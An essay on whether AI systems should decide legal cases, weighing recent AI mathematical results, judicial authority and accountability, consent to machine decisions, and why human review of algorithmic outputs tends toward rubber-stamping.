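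In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps.

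The general claim that AI cannot produce anything new is therefore false. Models may only recombine what people have already discovered, but recombination can be original. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Lord Atkin was original in the same sense when he combined a parable, an English judge's remark and an American ruling about a car.

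The results are weaker evidence about legal creativity. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind such proofs does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. One reason to take this seriously is that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. A new legal argument gets a comparable test only if someone takes it to court, which can take years, and the judges may still split three to two.

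Lawyers may also need novelty less than mathematicians do. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing publications that Bloom had missed. The mistake embarrassed OpenAI, but a lawyer would welcome a similar find, since a forgotten ruling in a client's favour is often more persuasive than an argument no court has accepted.

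### Why software can check a proof but not a legal argument

Mathematicians can accept a proof from an unreliable source because they can check it without trusting whoever produced it. A mathematician or a model rewrites the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and software then verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. A model may have tried thousands of flawed arguments first, but the software rejects them.

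Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and proved the right statement, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. People have to do that vetting because software can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about. People also have to judge whether a result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

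Parts of a legal argument can go through a similar check. Lord Atkin's reasoning looks like this in outline:

1. People must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours.
2. Someone who drinks from a sealed bottle is the manufacturer's neighbour.
3. The manufacturer must therefore take reasonable care not to injure that person.

Software could verify that the conclusion follows from its premises. But it would also accept Lord Buckmaster's argument that manufacturers owe strangers a duty only in a few exceptional cases, that ginger beer is not one of them, and that Stevenson therefore owed Donoghue nothing. Both arguments are valid, and the judges disagreed about the premises. Mathematicians can state their axioms before they begin, whereas the judges in *Donoghue* had to decide whether the law contained the neighbour principle at all. A clerk with a database could check that the cited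 cases exist and support the points made, but that would not have settled the question either.

A court's acceptance of an argument can also make it law, whereas a mathematician's acceptance of a proof can't make the Riemann Hypothesis true. The neighbour principle, at least in the form Lord Atkin gave it, was only a proposal until a majority of the House of Lords adopted it. Some legal philosophers would object that the majority discovered a principle already implicit in earlier cases. Even on their view, lower courts did not have to follow it until the Lords endorsed it.

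Mathematicians can also rely on a proof before they understand it. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", according to Hindustan Times. In law, a ruling is harder to separate from the understanding of it, because later judges use the reasons for a ruling to decide how far it extends. If the Lords had given reasons nobody could follow, Donoghue would still have had her claim, but the next judge, faced with a defective lift or a badly built house, would not have known whether the ruling applied.

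### Who may change the law

A good argument is not enough to change the law. When the Scottish appeal court rejected Donoghue's claim, Lord Hunter dissented, reaching the same result as the House of Lords later did. His colleagues outvoted him, so the law stayed as it was. A machine with an excellent argument has even less power to change the law, because it has no vote.

Sir Geoffrey Vos expects machines to decide many routine cases, but he wants people to keep this part of the work. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, Vos (2026) argued that humans will remain crucial to developing legal principles as culture and society change. He said machines will "probably" not be able to develop the law for the benefit of humanity as human judges can. This is a prediction about what machines can do, and the mathematical results are a reason to treat it cautiously. The objection about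 authority would remain even if the prediction proved wrong.

It may be difficult to automate routine cases and still leave legal development to people, because important cases can look routine at first. Donoghue was a shop assistant claiming £500 for an illness, and a recent precedent, *Mullen*, was against her. An automated procedure that applied it would have rejected her claim. Vos wants human judges to make the final decisions on appeal, which would let a judge reconsider such claims, but only if the losing party appeals. Donoghue could not provide security for Stevenson's legal costs, and her appeal went ahead only because the Lords let her proceed as a pauper.

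### Would the law change more slowly?

Machines could slow legal change even where no single decision is wrong. Vos describes the calculation of personal injury damages as largely mechanical, once a machine has access to every relevant recent ruling. Suppose courts award an average of 10,000 for a certain injury, and judges set awards each year 4% above the previous year's average because they increasingly recognise how much the injury disrupts people's lives. After ten years the average is about 14,800. If a machine instead decides 80% of the cases and awards exactly the previous year's average, while judges decide the rest as before, the average rises by 0.8% a year and reaches about 10,800. Each automated award matches recent practice, but the machine's own earlier awards come to make up most of that practice.

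A programmer could add an annual increase, but someone would have to choose the figure, which is a policy decision much like setting the threshold for a flag. Slower change also lets people plan around stable law, and many lawyers think that large changes should come from elected legislatures. The example also assumes that the judges are moving in the right direction. If they were becoming needlessly harsh, the machine's slowness to change would protect people.

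AI might also speed up legal change by helping people bring more arguments to court. Vos reports a noticeable increase in claims in the County Court, which hears most civil cases in England and Wales, as people use AI to prepare their documents. Many of his colleagues say AI has improved the submissions of people without lawyers. Some of these claimants may challenge precedents that nobody could previously afford to contest.

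### Does AI make texts more alike?

A judge who uses AI only for drafting could still drift towards standard reasoning. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model tuned using human feedback. Essays written with the tuned model resembled each other more than those written alone, while the basic model made no significant difference. The added similarity came mainly from the text the tuned model contributed, and the participants' own writing stayed just as varied.

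Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found a comparable trade-off in fiction. Readers rated short stories as more creative if the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but these stories were also more alike. Switching between models may not restore the variety, because Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions.

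None of these experiments involved lawyers or judges, and the two writing studies used models that are now old. The closest legal evidence is the 2026 study in which LLMs proposed sentences nearer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. Uniformity is also often desirable in law, and nobody loses anything if every eviction order explains the tenant's right to appeal in the same words. But unusual arguments could disappear as well. Before 1932 most authorities supported the manufacturer, so a judge who accepted a conventional first draft might never have considered the case for Donoghue.

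Dothan and Maučec (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *It is Our Flaws That Make Us Humane*. They warn that AI may free judges from some biases but also lead to inhumane outcomes, because human flaws help preserve the values people cherish. The argument is plausible for disagreement between judges, which leads to similar litigants being treated differently but also produces dissents that later courts can adopt. It is a weak defence of variation caused by fatigue or prejudice.

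### The lawyer and the judge

The tenant's lawyer may take a new argument from a colleague, a foreign ruling or an LLM. She has to check that the authorities it cites are real, and the landlord's lawyer will look for weaknesses. If the argument is bad, the judge can reject it, and the law stays the same.

A judge who adopts the argument decides the tenant's case with it and, in a higher court, may bind other judges. She therefore has to understand it well enough to explain why it is right and where it stops applying, and she has to let both sides respond. Suppose that after the hearing an LLM suggests that reminders should count only if the landlord had reason to think the tenant could read them. Neither side has raised this point. If she adopts it immediately, the landlord loses on an argument he had no chance to answer, although he might have shown that he telephoned the hospital and that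 a nurse promised to pass on the message. If she first invites both sides to comment, it matters much less that the idea came from an LLM.

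## Authority, accountability and the right to a human decision

Some people would refuse to let an AI system decide legal cases even if it could invite both sides to comment, weigh their answers and decide as well as a good judge. Most objections to automated judging concern things that machines do badly, so they would be much weaker against such a system. Seekins, in *Preferring humans to AI*, writes that AI may inform and guide people but must not make decisions over them, even if its decisions are likely to be better or fairer. Lawyerly reports that a top judge believes human experience must remain central to judging, although he accepts that AI can adjudicate as fairly as judges in civil law countries.

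Other judges find the prospect unsettling. Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, said in August 2026 that he is kept awake by the fear that AI might one day produce more predictable and fairer outcomes than judges ever could (Neilson, 2026, *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night*). If that happened, the case for human judges would have to rest on something other than the quality of their decisions. The law professor Lyria Bennett Moses, quoted in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), lists outputs, outcomes and processes as the things to consider before a court lets AI decide. The remaining arguments are mostly about process, particularly who decides.

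### Deciding for the state

A ruling differs from an opinion because the state enforces it. If the judge orders the tenant to leave, bailiffs can change the locks. Her authority to make that order, like her power to show mercy, comes from her office. The order therefore binds the tenant even if it is wrong, until a higher court sets it aside. Even a very accurate AI system would not have this authority unless legislation granted it.

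Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, says the right to a human judicial decision is so entrenched that only legislation could change it, even for routine decisions such as injury damages. But legislatures already let software calculate taxes and benefits, and they could extend this to small claims. The need for an appointed decision-maker therefore means that a legislature would have to authorise an AI judge, but whether the legislature should do so is a separate question.

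Judicial independence is harder to protect through legislation. Judges in most democracies have secure posts, so a minister who dislikes their rulings cannot dismiss them. A government that wants 1,000 judges to be stricter with sick tenants has to publicly change the law or win an appeal. If one AI system decided all those cases, the government might be able to get the same result by having the system updated without announcing it.

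Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, has warned that standardised prompts, summaries and risk scores could eventually lead to standardised outcomes, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. Courts would still look independent while relying on technology they could not inspect or control. They could reduce the risk by owning their systems, locking the version in use and publishing every change. This would require technical staff who answer to the judges rather than to a ministry or a supplier.

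### Who answers for a wrong decision

Judges are less accountable in some ways than suggested by the common view that someone must answer for a ruling. In England and the United States, for example, a losing party usually cannot sue the judge, however careless the ruling was.

| Form of accountability | Human judge | System deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gives reasons, which may not be her real ones | Can generate reasons, which may not reflect how it reached the result |
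| Correction | A higher court can reverse her | A court can reverse it if the law allows an appeal |
| Sanction | Can face discipline or removal for misconduct | The court can withdraw it, but that punishes nobody |
| Compensation | Rarely pays; the state sometimes does | The state or the supplier could pay if the law required it |

The clearest difference is in sanctions, and the law could partly make up for this by holding the people behind the system responsible. In July 2026, a taskforce chaired by Vos published a legal statement on liability for harm caused by AI. In its view, English private law is already likely to make businesses liable if they use a chatbot that harms consumers by giving them false information. A legislature could also make the court service liable for its system's mistakes, and a wrongly evicted tenant might then receive more compensation than she would for a judge's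 mistake.

Paying compensation for an error is different from answering for a decision. The official who bought the system can explain why he chose it and how often it errs, but he never considered whether this tenant could read her post in hospital. If she asks why she lost her home, the software can produce an explanation, but nobody can say "I decided it, and these were my reasons." That matters if she is owed not only a correct explanation but also a person who takes responsibility for it. Human decision-makers don't always take responsibility either, as the conduct of the officials behind Robodebt showed.

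### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, the law professors who think mercy cannot be automated, base that view on a broader principle they call *role-reversibility*, which they set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves, with the same consequences. They chose this argument because they expected objections based on machine error to weaken as the technology improved.

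A judge who evicts a tenant is subject to the same housing law and could, in principle, be evicted too, so judging is something that citizens do to one another as equals. A machine cannot lose its home or go to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

The roles are often hard to reverse in practice. A judge's salary makes her unlikely to fall 2,100 behind with her rent. Defenders of the principle can reply that her legal position is what counts, and that it is the same as the tenant's. This reply fails for a judge who rules on deportations, because a country normally cannot deport its own citizens. Either such hearings violate the principle, or the principle must allow for degrees of reversibility.

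Critics can also object that the decision-maker need not be liable to be judged, because the legislators who authorise automated evictions, and the voters who elect them, are themselves liable to be evicted. This objection seems right for rules. When legislators set the threshold at two months' rent, they made the decision and left only arithmetic to whoever applies it. But they did not decide what counts as a reasonable opportunity to pay, so whoever applies that standard must decide that themselves. Understood this way, role-reversibility would allow courts to automate rules but not standards or discretion.

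Requiring a human judge may also lead to more wrong decisions. If judges wrongly evicted 50 of every 1,000 tenants and an AI system wrongly evicted 30, keeping the judges would mean 20 more wrongful evictions per 1,000 tenants. Someone can value being judged by an equal and still think it doesn't justify those extra evictions.

### Doubt in the jury room

Juries fit role-reversibility best, because jurors are ordinary citizens who could one day be defendants. The political theorist Sonali Chakravarti adds that jurors should feel the weight of doubt when they decide whether to convict. In *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), the legal historian James Whitman traced the rule that jurors must be sure of guilt to Christian jurors' fear that condemning an innocent person could cost them their own salvation.

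A machine would have to treat doubt as a number. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this literally, a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If the defendant is guilty with probability *p*, the expected harm of convicting is 10 × (1 − *p*), and the expected harm of acquitting is *p*. Convicting does less expected harm if *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 91%.

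A well-calibrated system could apply this threshold more consistently than jurors do. But if it gave 100 defendants a 92% probability of guilt, it would convict them all, and about eight would be innocent. Jurors who feel uneasy about such a case may notice that a neighbour who was at home that night never testified, and acquit because that evidence is missing.

This defence of jurors depends on results, so better machines could undermine it. Anyone who would keep human jurors even if machines convicted fewer innocent people has to argue that a community should condemn a person only if someone has found it difficult. That argument is more persuasive for a murder trial than for a parking fine. It also counts against much of what courts do now, since most convictions in England and the United States come from guilty pleas or courts without a jury.

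In some countries the constitution limits the automation of legal decisions. Vos points out that Australia's constitution guarantees a jury in trials on indictment for federal offences, and he finds it hard to imagine a machine counting as a jury.

### What people find fair

Courts also depend on people obeying rulings they dislike. Francis Burt Chambers' *Sir Francis Burt Oration* (2023) describes judicial power as having a "consensual foundation built on confidence in the administration of justice". Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI could damage that confidence. In *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*, Botsford (2026) reports that Lord Reed asked students to imagine losing a dispute over a child because AI had decided it, and said he suspected they would not trust the legal process.

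His suspicion has some experimental support. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments to test whether the public shares the intuition that a day in court means a hearing before a human. Participants saw human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. In some circumstances, participants considered a robot court no less fair than a human one, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the public may not see the human advantage as irreducible.

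These results partly contradict The Nation (2026), which argues that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of being heard because they only compute. Robot judges seem able to reproduce some of that feeling, at least for people reading about someone else's case. A litigant who later learns that nobody listened may feel differently.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a human reviewer closes the gap. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. The mixed procedure eliminated the gap overall, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The gap disappeared among White and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals.

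The 2026 paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court could get most of the public reassurance that human review provides by having a judge glance at each of the algorithm's recommendations. Public confidence is therefore a poor test of whether the judge is really reviewing them, and the people least reassured by a token reviewer may be better judges of that.

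By contrast, *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found in surveys that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of representative scenarios, largely because of cost, speed and accuracy. The two sets of findings are compatible, because the robot court experiments compared human and AI judges with everything else equal, whereas consumers could consider that the algorithm was cheaper or faster. A person might think a human judge fairer and still choose an algorithm because it is faster.

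Some scholars treat the preference for human decision-makers as a prejudice, because in many settings people choose a human over a machine that performs better. This criticism applies to people who want accuracy and misjudge who provides it, but not to those who know the machine is more accurate and still want a person to decide.

### The case for the machine

Many people whose disputes are not decided by a machine will not get a judge either, though defenders of human judges often assume they will. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, said that AI could assess personal injury damages in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a hearing and decision might be about two years. Few buyers would go to court over a cheap faulty item, and in his 2026 lecture Vos added that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human intervention.

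Cost can make the right to a human judge worthless. Suppose a builder owes a customer 400. The customer has a 50% chance of winning in court, but suing would cost her 250 in fees and lost wages that she cannot recover. On average she would lose 50, so she does not sue. If a decision by a machine cost 20 and gave her the same chance, her claim would be worth 180 on average. Even if the machine's mistakes reduced her chance to 40%, the claim would still be worth 140, so she would be better off with the less accurate machine than with a court that is too expensive to use.

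People who do reach a judge may get a different result depending on which judge they draw, as studies of asylum decisions have found. Zoe McCallum makes a similar argument in a November 2026 essay on Inforrm's Blog. According to a commentary with the same title, *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026), McCallum argues that AI understands the law completely, is unaffected by the time of day and hallucinates far less than it used to. She accepts that it may be biased, but argues that humans are much more so.

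The claim about complete understanding is too strong, because models were recently still citing cases for points those cases did not support. How AI bias compares with judges' bias depends on the system and the judges, so it needs testing for each type of case. Downes objects that people can sense variations in a situation that they cannot name or explain, and thinks AI systems are "still toys in comparison" with the brain. But the bail research found that information the algorithm lacked helped only the stronger judges, and defendants cannot choose their judge.

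Vos warns against holding AI to a higher standard than people, since courts already accept human error and bias. Some legal scholars want people to have a right to demand automated decisions where machines outperform humans, and even want institutions to have a duty to provide them. Under such a rule, if a system were shown to be better at assessing damages, a court that kept claimants waiting for a judge would have to justify the wait.

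Opponents of using AI in simple cases make the good point that nobody knows a case is simple until someone has looked at it. A driver who stopped on a red line looks like any other offender until she explains that her passenger was having a seizure. A machine could ask drivers whether there was an emergency, but it would then have to decide whom to believe. This argument supports giving people an easy way to reach a human more than it supports making every driver wait for one, because most have no such explanation.

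### Estonia's "robot judge"

People who think that AI already judges small cases often point to Estonia. The story comes from a March 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer and his team to design a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000. Under the plan, a losing party could appeal to a human.

The ministry denied the report in a 2022 statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. It called the article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition. The ministry was instead looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

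Estonia's semi-automated payment orders, described earlier, fit that account. They are a simplified procedure for undisputed debts. The creditor enters the claim, the debtor receives it, and an order follows if the debtor does not object. If the debtor objects, the procedure ends and a judge must decide any dispute that continues, so the software never chooses between conflicting claims. Estonia's experience is evidence that courts can automate uncontested debt claims, but it cannot show how litigants would react to an AI judge, because litigants there have not had one.

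### Vos's position from 2024 to 2026

Vos has tried for several years to say which decisions should stay human, and his answer has changed. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Vos (2024) arranged decisions along a spectrum from mechanical ones, such as calculating a pension or injury damages, to "peculiarly human" ones, such as whether to remove a child from its parents or switch off life support. He thought most people would find it inconceivable that a machine should make the human ones.

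By May 2025, Vos considered this too unequivocal. He accepted that some people might prefer a machine to make a custody or end-of-life decision, because it would take the emotion out of it (Vos, 2025). He recalled a school debate about speed cameras in which most of his fellow pupils thought the public would never accept them.

He now relied more on finality. Someone who disagrees with an automated pension decision can go to court, but judicial decisions are "the end of the road". He recognized, however, that if a human judge hears appeals, the first decision is not final, so finality is no longer a reason to have a human make it.

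In April 2026 Vos said that citizens and businesses should accept a judicial decision from a machine instead of a human only with fully informed consent, and only after careful debate and the necessary legislation. Human judges would still make the final appellate decisions about people's basic legal rights. On injury damages, he cited as support a recommendation by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, to consider algorithmic systems for compensation claims.

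In his August 2026 lecture, he argued that consent is essential to the rule of law. He also repeated his 2025 view that an AI is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal under European human rights law. Yet he predicted that people would come to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes for economic reasons, and he left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human. He finds it hardest to distinguish a machine that assists a judge from one that decides, since a judge with 1,000 recommendations to check will end up approving them.

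Over these two years the emphasis moved from the subject of the case to the wishes of the parties. Relying on the parties' wishes allows for disagreement about which decisions should be human, but consent works badly where a decision affects someone who has no say. Two parents might agree to let a machine decide where their child lives, but the child, whom the decision affects most, has not agreed. Vos also asked whether offenders should be able to choose a machine to sentence them. Victims and the public have an interest in the sentence too, and an offender might choose whichever judge, human or machine, is expected to be more lenient.

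### Is consent free if the alternative is a two-year wait?

Arbitration is the easiest case for consent, because it already depends on the parties' agreement. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association's international centre announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Vos gives the limit on claims as either $25,000 or $50,000. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. Vos sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to this, though a court might refuse to enforce an award if it considered the procedure contrary to public policy.

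An injured person waiting for damages is in a different position. Vos expects acceptance of machine decisions to become "automatic" once parties realise how much faster and cheaper such decisions are. If so, it will be hard to tell whether people have given the informed consent he requires or have just clicked through a form.

A bad alternative does not by itself make consent unfree. A patient can freely agree to a painful operation because the illness is worse. But the surgeon did not cause the illness, whereas the state that offers a machine decision is also responsible for the wait for a human one. If most claimants choose the machine, the government may move judges to other work, and that wait could grow from two years to three. Later claimants would then have a less free choice because of what earlier claimants chose.

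The pressure also differs between the parties. Suppose a judge would award an injured claimant 10,000 in two years, while a system would award 9,000 today. If he cannot work and has rent to pay, he will probably take the 9,000. The insurer has handled thousands of such claims and knows which injuries receive lower awards from the system than from judges. It can agree to the system for those and insist on a judge for the rest. Each agreement looks voluntary, but claimants as a group receive less.

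In the eviction case, the tenant keeps her flat while she waits, so she would have little reason to accept a quick machine decision. A landlord might therefore put a consent clause in the lease, which she would sign before any dispute and without much choice. A defendant held in jail before trial is under the most pressure to accept one. If he can have a machine's verdict today or a human trial in eight months, he may choose the machine even if he is innocent.

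Consent would mean more if courts asked for it only after a dispute had arisen and told both sides how the system's awards compare with judges' awards. Courts would also have to offer a human hearing within a reasonable time. Otherwise, people might choose the system only to avoid a long wait, and their consent would not show that they prefer it to a judge.

### What an appeal to a human can repair

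Vos has suggested since 2024 that the chance to appeal to a human judge would make people more confident in machine decisions. Appeals would also correct some errors, but only those that someone notices and can afford to challenge. If a system gets 400 of 10,000 claims wrong and a quarter of the people harmed appeal, 300 errors remain even if every appeal succeeds. An injured claimant who received 9,000 may never learn that a judge would have awarded 10,000, so he has no reason to appeal.

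An ordinary appeal might not help him anyway. Vos notes that an appeal court does not allow an appeal just because it would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. One reason is that the trial judge, unlike the appeal judges, usually heard the witnesses. A machine that decides from documents alone has no such advantage. If appeal courts deferred to its findings in the same way, a human judge would be available in theory but would rarely reconsider the findings that mattered.

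People who accept a machine decision would therefore need a right to a fresh hearing, in which a judge reads the file and decides the case anew. For anyone who asked for one, this hearing would meet most of the concerns about authority and accountability, because an appointed person would make the decision and give reasons. But if many people asked, the queue would return. A court could discourage weak appeals by charging a fee, but the fee would deter poor litigants first, including those with strong cases.

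The timing of human review matters as much as its scope. If the system orders the tenant out in 14 days and the first available hearing is in five months, someone else may already be living in the flat by the time a judge agrees with her about the hospital and the reminders. A right to a human decision protects her home only if the eviction waits until the judge has decided.

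## Why human review turns into rubber-stamping

A judge who reviews an AI's proposed eviction order before it takes effect can protect the tenant sooner than an appeal could. But she has to notice that something is wrong, and reviewers often miss serious mistakes even when no AI is involved.

At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, for example, staff check as many as 30,000 requests a year for *default judgments* in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling without a hearing, which a claimant can request if the defendant does not respond to the claim. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt claims there, so there is rarely an opponent to point out a defect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff spend an average of four minutes on each case, verifying more than a dozen requirements. The files average about 55 pages,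 which leaves less than five seconds per page.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the ruling altogether, such as a debt too old to sue for. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% the claimant should have had to correct the papers first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none for the defects the audit covered, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. Lack of time probably explains much of this, but automation bias cannot, because the staff had no machine recommendation to follow.

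### Why reviewers miss a machine's errors

Adding a machine creates further reasons to approve too easily. Because of automation bias, a judge may not look for evidence against an output that seems complete. People judge a machine's work by signs that are reliable only for human work. A clerk who writes a clear, detailed account of the tenant's payments has almost certainly read the bank statements, but an LLM can write an equally clear account even if it missed one of them. People also have particular trouble spotting errors in tasks they do badly themselves, and those are often the tasks a court wants a machine to do.

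Research on people who monitor automated systems has found that their *vigilance*, the ability to notice rare and unpredictable events, also declines over time. It declines faster if the system seems very capable, and especially if they have other work to do at the same time. Some people look directly at conflicting information without registering it. A judge who reviews 50 draft orders a day from a system that gets 1% of them wrong will have no errors to find on about 60% of days. After several such days, she has little reason to expect an error in the next draft. Most of this research comes from outside the law, so nobody knows how quickly a judge's attention would fade.

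A draft can also influence a judge who reads it attentively, because it gives her a starting point. Judges are prone to anchoring, even on numbers that have nothing to do with the case. Birte Englich and colleagues (2006) showed this in experiments in which legal experts proposed criminal sentences, including one where the number came from rolling dice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence from real courts, including a study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues (2012) that used people's mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. A miscalculation adds no information about the defendant, so if sentences still move towards the mistaken recommendation, the number itself must be influencing the judge. In the eviction case, a draft that proposes instalments of 150 a month could lead the judge to settle on 130, although she would have chosen 100 without it.

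Time pressure makes this worse. Vos predicts that a judge with 1,000 recommendations to check will end up approving them because of "economic and time pressures", according to Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*. At four minutes per case, the time available in Los Angeles, 1,000 cases would take about 67 hours. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles files using detailed guidelines averaged 14.1 minutes per case. At that speed, 1,000 cases would take 235 hours, or almost six 40-hour weeks. A court that allows two weeks is in effect accepting that the judge will not check most of the cases properly.

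Over the years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need. A judge who only approves drafts misses the daily practice of weighing evidence and writing reasons. Studies of flying, driving and medical diagnosis have found that people get worse at tasks they leave to machines. The same could plausibly happen to judges, although those studies mostly concern practical skills. Newly appointed judges might never acquire the skill to review drafts well.

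### Blame

Reviewers also have to consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. When a defendant reoffends after release, the judge can point to the AI's recommendation if she followed it, but she alone is held responsible if she overrode it.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence of this effect in a natural experiment. Bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. They already had its predictions, so the recommendations gave them no new information about the risk. Even so, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

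Blame can also fall on a reviewer who had little chance of preventing the error. Suppose staff in Los Angeles had four minutes to check each AI-drafted ruling, and one of them missed that a debt was too old. The court could blame that person, even though the court chose the system and set the workload. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm. Suppliers also benefit, because a human reviewer can take on part of the liability for their product. If the reviewer takes the blame, neither the court nor the supplier has much incentive to find out whether the review works, so bad conditions can persist for years.

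### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also make things worse by overturning correct outputs. Suppose the machine errs at rate *e*, the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the errors she introduces make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

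If 50 of 1,000 draft orders are wrong and a tired reviewer corrects 30% of the errors, 35 remain. If she also overturns 2% of the 950 correct drafts, she adds 19 errors. The court then ends up with 54 wrong orders, four more than if nobody had reviewed them.

| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 5.4% |
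| 5% | 70% | 1% | 2.45% |
| 1% | 70% | 1% | 1.29% |

The more careful reviewer halves the number of errors when the machine errs in 5% of cases, but she increases it when the machine errs in 1%, because 1,000 drafts then contain only 10 errors for her to find and 990 correct drafts that she might spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if *d* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as large as *f*. This ratio is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 99 at 1%.

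The formula assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same when the machine changes. The research on vigilance suggests that *d* would fall as errors became rarer, which would make review of a very accurate machine even less useful. The formula also assumes that every output is either right or wrong, and that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output replaces it with a right one. But a judge could correctly reject a draft that refuses to suspend the eviction and then set instalments the tenant cannot pay. Because the formula requires a known correct answer, it fits the calculation of arrears better than the question of whether the tenant had a reasonable opportunity to pay. It also counts all errors equally, although wrongly evicting a tenant may be much worse than wrongly letting her stay for another month.

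Research on combining people and AI is broadly consistent with the formula. Wilson and colleagues describe a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making decisions and rose in tasks that involved creating something. Combining people and AI reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI was not. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine will often be wrong when she disagrees with it, unless she can tell which of its outputs to distrust.

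### The field trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first field trial of a risk score with real judicial decisions. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score described earlier. At a defendant's first hearing there, the judge either releases him on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail, a deposit he has to pay to get out of jail. If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the information behind them and a recommendation. Otherwise, the judge received no score. Only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which one was next, so prosecutors could not influence which cases got a score.

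In the early data, which cover 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.8% of defendants on a promise without seeing the score and 74.4% after seeing it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same data to measure how often the decisions matched the recommendations. This was possible even where the judge had not seen the score, because staff calculated it in every case.

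| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Released on a promise, although the recommendation was cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Required cash bail, although the recommendation was release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the score followed it 70% of the time, but in this table 70% is the agreement rate for decisions made without the score. Most of the agreement therefore had nothing to do with deference. Seeing the score increased agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. A court that saw its judges agree with a system in three out of four cases could easily mistake this for rubber-stamping.

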